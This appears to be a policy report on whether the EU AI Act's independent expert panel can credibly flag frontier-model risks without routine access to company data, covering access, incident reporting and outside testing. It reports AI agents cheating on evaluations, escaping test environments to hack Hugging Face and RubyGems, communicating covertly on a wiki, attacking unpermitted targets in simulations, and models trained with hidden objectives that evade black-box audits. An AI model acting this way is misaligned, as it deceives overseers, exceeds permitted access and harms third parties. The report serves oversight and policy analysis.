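# Can an independent expert panel credibly flag systemic risks from frontier AI models without routine access to company data?

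## What the EU panel is and what it can see

The scientific panel of independent experts is a group of 60 specialists that advises the European Commission on the risks of the most capable AI models. It exists under Article 68 of the AI Act, the European Union's general AI law of June 2024. Its members can formally warn the regulator about a particular model, but they have no standing right to see a company's test results or its records of how people use the model. They must ask the Commission to obtain anything they want from a company. The credibility of the panel's warnings depends first on who its members are and what information they can see.

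### Models, providers and the AI Office

A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of tasks, such as those behind chatbots and agents. According to a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, the Act's definition covers such a model however the company puts it on the market, and includes the assumption that other businesses can build it into their own products. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. The provider is the company that develops a model and places it on the market.

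The Act uses "systemic risk" narrowly, to mean a risk of large-scale harm in the EU that stems from the most capable general-purpose models. A chatbot's mistake on one customer's tax return would not count. The Act presumes that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), according to *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an explainer from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. The Commission can also add a model to the class based on its capabilities or reach.

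The regulator learns much of what it knows about these models through a code of practice. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code, published in July 2025, as a voluntary tool that companies can use to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral have signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not listed as a signatory. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show their compliance in some other way.

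The safety chapter, which the institute reproduces in full (Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*), names four systemic risks that every signatory must examine:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or of people who take high-stakes decisions

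The chapter's chairs wrote it with 5 to 15 companies in mind. They warned at the time that the computing threshold might soon cover hundreds of models.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Its full powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and it can now demand documents, run evaluations, ask for access to models and seek fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The evaluation unit has 36 staff, while the chairs of the safety chapter had asked for a safety unit of 100. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

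An amending law of July 2026 gave the Office sole supervision of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, so one authority now oversees both the product, such as a chatbot, and the model underneath. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the same law also expands the Office's powers and means it receives more incident reports.

### The panel's members, tasks and independence

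Article 68 of the AI Act requires the Commission to set up the panel, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets its working rules. Article 68(3), reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, lists the panel's tasks. The most relevant here is alerting the AI Office to possible systemic risks. A qualified alert ("alert" for short) is the panel's formal, reasoned warning under Article 90, and a majority of members must vote for it.

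The panel also helps develop methods and benchmarks for measuring what models can do, advises on which models belong in the systemic-risk class, contributes to tools and templates, and supports the national authorities that police AI products in their own markets. For each task, the Commission may appoint a member to lead it, called the rapporteur, and two contributors. Members may also start an alert on their own initiative, apparently without pay, because the Implementing Regulation provides fees only for tasks that the AI Office has requested.

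The Commission opened its call for panel members on 16 June 2025 and asked for a PhD or equivalent experience (European Commission, *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel*, 2025). Applications closed in September, and the Commission announced the 60 appointments on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026).

That timetable upset an earlier plan. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* that in July 2025 the Commission intended to rely on the panel's alerts during the year before its own investigative powers began. The panel did not exist for ten of those twelve months.

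Members serve renewable two-year terms. At least four-fifths must be nationals of EU countries or of Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, which are also in the European Economic Area. No country in that group may have more than three members, and each should have at least one if a suitable candidate applies. On the European Commission's published list, 49 of the 60 members meet the nationality test, one more than the minimum, and all 27 EU countries have a member. The other eleven members include two Canadians, one of them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, two Americans and two Britons. Most members work at universities. The chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland and the vice-chair is Nicolas Moës of Belgium. The members proposed both, and the Commission makes the appointments.

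The independence rules mainly concern ties to industry. During their term, members may not be employed by, or have a contract with, any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models where that could affect their independence. They must publish a declaration of interests that also covers close family, and they may not take instructions from anyone.

The wording leaves room for some ties to AI companies. The closing qualification could be read as allowing a harmless contract, such as an ordinary software subscription, but somebody has to judge which contracts are harmless. The ban also runs only for the term of office, so a former employee of an AI company can join. And it applies to the expert personally, so a member whose research institute takes money from a provider would seem to have to declare that interest, but perhaps would not be barred. Such ties are not unusual in a field where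 many experts have worked at one of a handful of companies, but they mean that guarding against conflicts of interest depends heavily on the public declarations.

The panel's independence from the Commission is less clear. The Commission selects the members, can dismiss those who break the rules, and appoints the rapporteurs in consultation with the chair. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, run the secretariat. Members are free to reach their own conclusions, but the Commission, which will receive those conclusions, controls much of how they work. Whether that matters in practice will depend on cases where the panel and the Commission disagree.

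### Who sees what

Routine access means a standing right to see a provider's models, logs, test results or staff without a separate request each time. The panel does not have this right. Its members have query access to released models, as any customer does, so they can send a model inputs and read its outputs but cannot see its internals, training data or logs.

The table compares the panel's position with that of four others. It assumes the provider has signed the Code's safety chapter. An external evaluator is an organisation outside the provider that tests a model, often under an agreement that gives it special access. A serious incident is an event, such as serious harm or a serious security breach, that a provider must report to the AI Office.

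| | Provider | AI Office | External evaluator, by agreement | Panel | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model outputs** | Everything | Query access, samples from the provider's tests, more on demand | Query access, often with the model's reasoning and versions with fewer safeguards | Query access | Query access |
| **Safety reports** | Writes them | Full text | Its own findings, plus earlier results where relevant | Published summary; more only through the AI Office | Published summary, if there is one |
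| **Incident reports** | Writes them | First report within 2 to 15 days | What the provider shares | Only through the AI Office | Press reports and voluntary statements |
| **Usage logs** | Holds those of its own services | On demand | No general right | Only through the AI Office | Nothing |
| **Models used only inside the company** | Everything | Outline of future plans; incidents, though coverage is in dispute | If the provider invites it in | Only through the AI Office | What the provider discloses |

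The AI Office's column is fuller than the panel's because companies send their documents to the Office under the safety chapter. The two most important are the Framework and the Model Report. The Framework describes how a company manages systemic risk in general, and the company sends it to the Office unredacted within five business days of approving it. The Model Report covers a particular model and is due by the time the model goes on the market, although the Office can accept a delay of up to 15 business days if it gets an interim version first. The Code allows redactions in a Model Report only where national security law requires them.

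A Model Report must contain the company's reasons for thinking the risks are acceptable, every test result relevant to those risks, and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The Office can ask for more samples. It can also ask for a detailed description of the model's architecture and safeguards, which companies must keep ready but need not send unless asked. Companies generally have to update the reports for their most capable models every six months. They publish only a summary, and only so far as it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may remove sensitive commercial information from it.

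The deadline for an incident report depends on the harm. A company has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The first report gives the chain of events and the model's part in it. An analysis of the root cause, including the inputs that led to the harmful outputs, can come later.

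The panel appears only once in this process, when companies list possible risks and the chapter has them consider relevant information from the panel and other bodies. The chapter does not give the panel copies of Frameworks, Model Reports or incident reports.

The Implementing Regulation has no article on giving the panel Model Reports that the AI Office already holds. It does let the panel make a request for assistance, which asks the Commission to send a provider a formal demand for documents (a request for information under Article 91) and to share the reply. A third of the members must first authorise the request, and only the rapporteur and contributors receive the reply. Because this procedure covers material the Commission has yet to obtain, on a strict reading the panel might have to ask the Commission to demand from a company a document that the Commission's own AI Office already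 holds. The Office may well find a more sensible way to share material with members whose advice it wants, but a member cannot claim a right to read a particular Model Report.

There are few examples so far of how the panel works in practice. It held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about models escaping their developers' control, and its members then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The announcement does not state whether the members will read the companies' answers.

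External evaluators can get much more access to a model than the panel can. Under the safety chapter, companies should normally have qualified outsiders test a model before release, with access that may extend to its internal activity, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. The chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. After release, evaluators should also get free access for continued testing, and companies generally may not delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. A panel member could not easily also serve as an external evaluator, because evaluators who need confidential information must agree to protect it, and such an agreement with a provider may conflict with the panel's rule on contracts. It would be simpler for the Commission to use its power to appoint a panel member to evaluate a model on its behalf.

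People outside the company see least in the bottom row of the table. A company must file a Model Report only when it puts a model on the market, so it can use a stronger model internally for months without filing one. Its reports on released models must outline what it plans to develop over the next six months, and signatories have committed to track and report serious incidents over a model's whole life, including development. But it is unsettled how far the Act itself applies before release. After AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked outside organisations in 2026, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported open questions about whether the law covers models that escape a testing environment.

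### Three tests for a credible warning

Credibly flagging a systemic risk involves three separate tests, and the panel could pass one and fail the next.

The panel has to notice a risk before it can flag it, which may take less access than one would think. A member can come across a dangerous ability while using a released model, and the panel can learn of incidents from the news. It has more difficulty noticing risks that leave no trace outside the company, such as a pattern of misuse visible only in usage logs or a troubling result from an unreleased model.

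The panel then has to support the claim with evidence. The legal bar is fairly low, some way short of proof. The panel needs reason to suspect that there is a concrete and identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class, and it must set out the facts and its reasons. Still, a model's outputs alone provide only limited evidence. Sixty successful attempts to extract instructions for a cyberattack would show that a model can give them, but not how often real users try or whether the company's monitoring catches and blocks those who do. The company has the data on both points.

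Other people also have to believe the claim and act on it. The AI Office decides whether to take measures in response to an alert or close it, and the provider can answer with internal figures that the panel has never seen. The alert doesn't have to settle the dispute, because the Office can use its own powers to find out who is right, and a well-founded suspicion may be enough for it to start. Much then depends on whether the Office can check what a company sends it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports on an open letter to EU leaders from civil-society groups that doubt it can do so yet. They argue that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on companies' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

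## Spotting a possible risk from public and reported information

A panel member can read a good deal without asking any company for data. Providers publish documents about their models, outside groups test the models, and occasionally a victim or an employee speaks up. But someone chose to release each piece of this information, and some of it came out months after the event.

### What companies publish

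When a company releases a frontier model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes how it tested the model and what safeguards it added. Most large developers also publish a safety framework, which sets out the risks that would make them hold a model back. These documents are often the only public account of a company's internal tests. Companies tend to publish them around release day and choose what to include.

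The Code of Practice leaves companies most of that choice. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the text of the safety chapter, requires a published summary to include "high-level descriptions" of the risk results and the safeguards. A sentence stating that the model gave novices little help with a dangerous task would probably be enough, but a panel member couldn't tell from it how many novices took part or how hard the testers pushed the model. Companies can skip the summary for a model that is at least as safe as an accepted reference model.

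*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Xiong, Liang and Bommasani, 2025) scored 13 developers of foundation models (roughly the same thing as general-purpose models) on how much they disclose, out of 100. It assessed the companies and their flagship models on subjects from training data to risk mitigation and economic impact. Seven companies submitted reports about themselves, and the research team wrote the other six, including those for Anthropic and xAI (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025). The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024. Scores fell into three clusters, at around 75, 35 and 15, with IBM at the top (Stanford University, 2025).

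The drop is hard to interpret because in 2025 the team revised its indicators for the first time and added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. These changes may account for part of it. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, which the added companies can't explain, though the new indicators might explain some of it. The scores are also getting old, since they are based on models such as Claude 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5, and on practice from before the AI Office could impose fines.

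The panel can learn more from where companies disclose least than from their average transparency score. Xiong and colleagues found companies most opaque about training data, training compute, and how people use the models after release and with what effect. A panel member worried about large-scale manipulation would most want the information about use and its effects. IBM's first place is less helpful, since IBM doesn't build frontier models.

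The Future of Life Institute also compares companies' safety practices. Its background sheet *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) sets out the Code's rules on incident reports as a reference point. Such a comparison can show whether a company has a procedure for telling governments about incidents, but not how many incidents the company did not disclose.

### What outsiders find

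External evaluators sometimes publish findings that a provider might not have stressed. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, reported in the first half of 2026 that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks (cited in Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). One model, told to update a web app, took a screenshot of a fake version instead. A few months later, OpenAI agents broke out of a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face to get the answers to a benchmark. A panel member could hardly have predicted that from METR's report, but the report was a good reason to ask how companies isolate their tests. Evaluators still depend on the provider for anything beyond query access, so the provider strongly influences what they examine and when.

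Incident databases are less direct sources. *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in the incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), is an AI-generated summary dated 21 July, the day OpenAI came forward and five days after Hugging Face announced the breach. Such databases are more useful for counting and comparing cases than for giving a first warning.

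Victims are usually faster. DW reports that Hugging Face's co-founder, Clement Delangue, had suspected a frontier lab because the attacking agent was so sophisticated. But victims often can't tell where an attack came from. RubyGems, a registry where programmers share code, suspended new registrations for four days from 12 May 2026 and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). A panel member could have read about the suspension in May but had no particular reason to pay attention to it, because no outsider had yet publicly connected it with an AI company.

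Security researchers linked AI agents to the RubyGems attack in September, according to *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* (Kovacs, 2026). Outside researchers also traced about 18,000 posts on a disused German wiki to OpenAI agents, which had messaged each other there for two months in the spring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. In both cases the agents had left traces on public systems and someone able to interpret them happened to look, but nobody is responsible for checking all such systems.

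### Insiders and hearings

Insiders can supply facts that can't be found in public information. According to PYMNTS, Reuters based its account of the wiki episode on a research publication and two sources familiar with the matter. The Next Web notes that Reuters also established that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks before saying anything, which an outsider could not have learned from the wiki's posts.

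The Code offers such people some protection if they give competent authorities information about systemic risks that they have reasonable grounds to believe. Companies should avoid retaliating against them, including through dismissal, demotion or legal action. This provision is part of a list joined by "and/or", so it looks more like an example of good practice than a firm duty. Signatories must also tell users, other developers and third parties about any direct channels for reporting incidents to the company or to the AI Office.

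None of these channels leads to the panel. An engineer who emailed a professor on the panel, instead of writing to the AI Office, might be less clearly protected, because the Code's protection refers to authorities and the panel is an advisory body. The AI Office could pass on a tip, since it helps run the panel's secretariat, but the panel's rules don't seem to require it to.

The panel has one way to gather evidence on a question it chooses. Under Article 7(5) of the Implementing Regulation, it can hold thematic hearings with stakeholders, including to prepare an alert. If at least three members want a hearing, the chair may ask the secretariat to organise it. That is far fewer than the third of all members needed to request company data. A hearing could bring together a victim, the researchers who traced an attack and an evaluator who had tested the model.

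Article 7(5) gives the panel no power to make anyone attend or answer, though. The European Commission must also publish the hearing's participants and conclusions. That is sensible for a public body, but it makes a hearing a poor place for a nervous employee to speak up. Companies would probably send people comfortable with the expected questions. A hearing therefore seems better suited to testing an explanation of something already partly known than to discovering it.

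### The duty to report serious incidents

Companies decide what to disclose in most of the sources above. The duty to report serious incidents is meant to take away some of that choice. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office "without undue delay".

The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences. An AI system must have led, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

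- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that many of these terms are vague or undefined. The European Commission tries to clarify them in its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), but only for the separate duty on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. Providers of general-purpose models still have to judge for themselves what counts as "serious".

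The definition doesn't mention hacking as such, but the Code adds it, with a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) out of secure storage. The deadline for the first report is counted from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, so a company that doesn't look closely gets more time. If the incident remains unresolved, the company must update its report at least every four weeks. The final report, with the root cause, is due within 60 days of the company putting corrective measures in place, so even a company that meets every deadline might take months to explain what happened.

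The reports may leave out near misses, which the Code defines as situations where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Companies must include them only where monitoring after release has found a pattern connected to an actual serious incident. If an agent escapes its test environment and an engineer shuts it down in time, the Code requires no report, although the panel might particularly want to know about such an event.

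The Commission published a reporting template in November 2025 and made clear that filing a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The EU duty has gaps but is broader than most. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* found that as of July 2025 only China and the EU had imposed such a duty. Some US states have since passed their own. According to Arnold and Llerena, the laws of California, New York and Illinois arguably didn't require a report even on the Hugging Face breach. Three of the four categories of reportable incident in those laws require actual harm, and the fourth requires that a model deceive its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

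#### Whether the duty covers internal testing

The agents in the best-known cases of 2026 escaped during internal testing, and lawyers disagree about whether the reporting duty covers such testing. In Article 2(8), the European Union exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on models before they go on the market or into service. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that this exemption probably puts the breach outside the reporting rules. Lawyers cited by Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, also hold that the exemption keeps testing outside the rules.

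The Commission takes the opposite view. It told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that providers' duties run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The Code's commitment to incident reporting throughout a model's life supports this view. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus, because the Act is product legislation built around ideas like placing a product on the market.

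Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, take a position in between. They argue that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. (Herbosch sits on the panel.) The agents in that breach ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had recently launched when it disclosed the breach, and on a more capable model that it had not released. The exemption is harder to invoke for a model already on the market. However, OpenAI said the unreleased model was chiefly responsible, and the case for a duty to report would have been weaker if that model had acted alone.

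Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, reads the exemption as covering only work done before a model is deployed, even inside the company. On that reading, an unreleased model doing everyday work for a company's engineers could fall under the Act, while a safety test of the same model before that would not. Apollo adds that the position of general-purpose models remains uncertain. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. This exclusion may help the Commission, although it seems to be meant for planned trials rather than escapes.

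The lawyers' reading probably fits the text better, although the Commission's is closer to the purpose of the rules. Until a court decides, a company has a reasonable argument for not reporting a testing incident. Companies that signed the Code have promised to do more, but their promise can't widen the Act's scope.

### What OpenAI reported and what it didn't

Three incidents involving OpenAI's agents show how differently the duty can work out for one provider in one year.

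| Incident | When it happened | Who made it public | Report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| **RubyGems** | May 2026 | Outside researchers, in September | No formal report as of 18 September |
| **German wiki** | Spring 2026 | Outside researchers, by early September | Accounts conflict |
| **Hugging Face** | July 2026 | The victim, on 16 July | Yes |

OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face breach, the most serious of the three. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the Office knew about the RubyGems incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" fairly narrowly.

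That doesn't establish that OpenAI broke the rules. OpenAI said its agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it couldn't confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws. If OpenAI is right, the episode may not have been a serious cybersecurity breach. If the researchers are right, the five-day deadline probably applied, but it's unclear when it started. If it started on 12 September, when news reports carried OpenAI's confirmation, it ended the day before Euractiv's article. If OpenAI had known since May, it would have missed the deadline by months. An outsider can't determine whether there was a serious breach or when the deadline started, because both depend on OpenAI's logs and internal messages.

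It can be hard for outsiders to establish whether a company has reported an incident. Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. The Next Web, citing Reuters, wrote that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier had confirmed a filing but would not say when it arrived. The second account is probably right because it rests on a named official, but without the date, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met the deadline. The Next Web also points out that no deadline clearly applies to an incident with no theft and no demonstrated measurable harm.

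### Whether reports reach the panel

The panel has no automatic right to copies of incident reports, though the AI Office may show members some of them or brief them in general terms. According to the European Commission, the Office described its first enforcement actions at the panel's meeting on 23 November 2026, but the Commission did not mention incident reports in its announcement.

Panel members helped write questions for OpenAI and Anthropic about all instances in which models had breached containment, and whether these had affected the EU. An authority with a complete set of reports would have less need to ask. Uuk says the Commission also wanted information about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, a problem that could lead a company to miss incidents in its own systems.

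If the panel doesn't see the reports, it could learn of an incident from the press weeks after the Office does. It would also miss smaller incidents that never make the news, and a run of these at several companies might be better evidence of a systemic risk than one spectacular hack. The Office could spot such a pattern itself, but the panel has 60 outside experts partly because they may notice things the Office doesn't.

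### What silence can mean

A company that has announced no incidents this year may have had none, may have had some and kept quiet, or may have had some without knowing. Outside researchers, not OpenAI's monitoring, exposed the wiki takeover. Küsters makes a related point about monitoring a model's written reasoning: spotting trouble in a single run is very different from raising an alarm across millions of runs.

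A company's silence is more reassuring if the company would probably have disclosed a failure. Suppose a panel member starts with a 30% estimate that a company has had a serious containment failure (the numbers are invented). If such a company would disclose nine failures in ten, silence should lower the estimate to about 4%. If it would disclose only two in ten, the estimate should fall only to about 26%. In general, with a starting estimate *p* and a disclosure rate *d*, the estimate after silence is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*). The member can make a reasonable guess at *p* from what the model can do, but nobody outside the company has a good figure for *d*.

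The 2026 cases offer only rough hints about when companies disclose incidents. OpenAI was not the first to publicize any of the three incidents in the table. Google announced in September that a Gemini model had got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, but journalists and regulators were already asking about such cases by then. That same week, OpenAI published further examples of misbehaving models and a plan for faster reporting. Companies seem to disclose more when people are already looking, which is little help to a panel trying to spot a risk before others do.

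The public record can also make the more honest companies look worse. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies which volunteer information will face more scrutiny than those that don't. A panel that only counted public incidents would tend to issue alerts about the companies that disclose more, which would give the others a reason to keep disclosing little.

Some risks are much less likely than others to show up in public information. The victim of a cyberattack may announce it. Manipulation of public opinion may affect millions of people without any of them noticing much, and the evidence would mostly be in AI companies' usage logs. Failed attempts to get help with a biological weapon would also leave evidence in those logs.

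The panel's largest blind spot is probably models used only inside a company. Arnold and Llerena expect developers to be the earliest and most sophisticated users of their own models, often with fewer safeguards than customers get, and they think the gap between internal and released models may grow as AI does more of the research. Customers can't query an internal model, and it may have no system card. OpenAI's three incidents came to light because agents reached somebody else's computers and left traces there. If an agent had copied itself around its developer's own network, or secretly tampered with the training of its successor, no outside company like Hugging Face would have been able to announce it. The panel would probably learn of such an event only if the company or an employee disclosed it, or if the Commission asked.

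## Testing and measuring a model from outside the company

A panel member who suspects that a released model is dangerous can start testing it the same day, without asking anyone. A few hours may be enough to show that the model gives harmful answers. It is much harder to show how often it gives them, what it could do without its safeguards, or that it lacks a dangerous ability, and a tester usually needs the company's help to do so.

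### What each kind of access can support

Researchers usually describe access by how far into the model a tester can see. Black-box access lets the tester query the model. Grey-box access adds some of the model's intermediate calculations and often the option of fine-tuning it (training it further on examples the tester chooses). White-box access adds the model's internals, including its activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer). *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three levels of access based on these categories, how much the company tells evaluators, and how much time they get.

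The panel's query access falls short of even black-box access, the lowest level in that scheme. A black-box evaluator tests the model before release, and may get its written reasoning and a version without safety training or filters. Charnock and colleagues warn that a tester limited to the public product can't evaluate a model reliably, because guardrails may hide its capabilities and usage limits may keep the sample too small.

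| What the tester gets | A claim it can support | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **The public product** | A customer can get this harmful output | What the model could do without its safeguards; how often real users get such output |
| **A version with safeguards off** | The model is able to do this | Whether the safeguards would stop a real attacker |
| **Fine-tuning** | The model could do this after a little more training | How the released version behaves |
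| **Internals** | The model probably recognised the test, or held something back | How far to trust the reading, since these methods raise false alarms |
| **Training data** | The company, or someone else, trained the model on this | Whether the training took hold |
| **Usage logs** | This happens about so often in real use | Misuse that nobody has detected; what a model without users would do |

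Casper and colleagues argued against relying on queries alone in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), when models were much weaker. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) builds on their argument that query tests can find only surface failures, which a tester can trigger with the right input. Its audit used the models' internals and often found substantial bias in models that had shown little in query tests. Most third-party evaluations still rely on black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

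Companies can also refuse to give evaluators special access. In September 2026 Anthropic reportedly left the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, out of the pre-release tests of Mythos 5.1. This was the first time the institute had missed such tests of an Anthropic model, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). Evaluators are often short of time too. Charnock and colleagues note that the institute and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with the Code's 20 business days. Some agreements also give the company a say in how results are worded. Anthropic could review and edit the summary that METR (2026) wrote of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, although METR signed off on the final text. The Commission can order a formal evaluation under Article 92 without relying on the company's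 goodwill.

### What a test with the safeguards off can establish

The AI Security Institute recently showed how much an outsider can establish with the right version of a model. It built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, let three OpenAI models attack it, and published the results on 1 December 2026. Zero Energy had stronger security than the institute's earlier simulations and, unlike them, no weak point planted for models to find, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the network took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

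GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, but took longer and had a median cost of $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the team had expected the network to stay secure for much longer.

Twelve successes in twelve runs support a strong claim about ability. If the model's true success rate were *p*, the chance of twelve successes in a row would be *p*^12, which falls below 5% once *p* is under about 78%. If the runs are independent, one can therefore be 95% confident that GPT-6.2 Astra breaks into this network at least 78% of the time under the same conditions.

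Those conditions favored the model. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the model's cyber safeguards, so the results don't cover the version on sale. A panel member who tried the same test on the public product would probably get refusals, which would make it hard to tell whether the model could have done the task without the safeguards. With the safeguards off, the institute could measure what the model would be able to do if they failed.

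OpenAI had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability when it launched the model, and the institute said its test results supported that rating. The results would have been more useful to a regulator if OpenAI had claimed the model was not Critical. Either way, the panel can cite the published results in an alert without having any access of its own.

A test with safeguards off can also measure what a model attempts unprompted. In September the AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra cybersecurity exercises in a fully simulated setting, with the model's cyber classifiers (the filters meant to block attacks) turned off. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attacked targets it had no permission to attack more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 did. The comparison between models is probably more reliable than the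 attack rates, because another language model simulated the outside world and real systems may respond differently.

### What it means to find nothing

Also in September, the security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra and saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, though its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* still concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. The institute's results for the same model came out less than three months later. The two results are compatible, since the targets differed and "hardened" can mean many things, but anyone who had taken Irregular's finding as the limit of the model's ability would have been badly wrong. A failed attempt may just mean that the tester needed a better method, more time or a different target.

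Statistics set a limit even where the tester does everything right. Suppose a panel member sends a model 10,000 queries and gets no harmful output. If harmful outputs occur at a true rate *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent queries is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^10,000 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 / 10,000

Statisticians call the shortcut 3/*n* the "rule of three". The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. At a rate of 3 in 10,000, a billion queries would produce 300,000 harmful outputs.

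The figure of 300,000 is only an upper bound on the number of harmful outputs in a billion. The true number could be zero, and the provider would be right to object if a panel member cited the bound as an estimate. The test can't distinguish a model with no harmful outputs from one with hundreds of thousands. To lower the bound to 1,000 in a billion, the panel member would need about 3 million queries without a single harmful output, and each further tenfold reduction would take ten times as many queries.

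In practice the bound is usually looser, because it assumes that the checker catches every harmful output. If an automated checker misses one in five, the bound rises to 3.75 in 10,000, or 375,000 in a billion. The bound also assumes that the test queries resemble real use, but an outsider has only a rough idea of what real users ask. A company can search the billion conversations directly. It will also miss some cases, but it doesn't have to extrapolate from 10,000 queries.

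Finding a harmful output supports a much firmer conclusion than finding none, because one confirmed output proves that such outputs exist. Testers can improve their chances of finding one by asking for the specific output they fear instead of sampling ordinary questions. But they then can't say how common the problem is in ordinary use, because real users ask different things.

### Finding behaviour that a model hides

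Random queries are least likely to reveal behaviour that appears only in particular circumstances or that a model has learned to conceal. Several research teams have studied this by planting such behaviour in a model and asking auditors to find it, so the researchers can check the auditors' findings against what they planted.

The best-known of these experiments is *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., March 2025), a study led by researchers at Anthropic. They trained a language model to do whatever it believed its automated graders would score highly, including things the graders rewarded by mistake, such as putting chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only send queries, did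 not. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) puts the success rate of direct questioning in that study at 0% under realistic conditions.

The experiment shows that people who don't know what they are looking for can find a hidden objective when they have good access, but it doesn't give a success rate for audits in general. Four teams are also too few to prove that outsiders need deep access, though people often cite the result as proof. If access made no difference and exactly one team was bound to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team that could only query the model. That team may also have been less skilled or less lucky. And because it lacked both the weights and the training data, the comparison can't show which of the two mattered.

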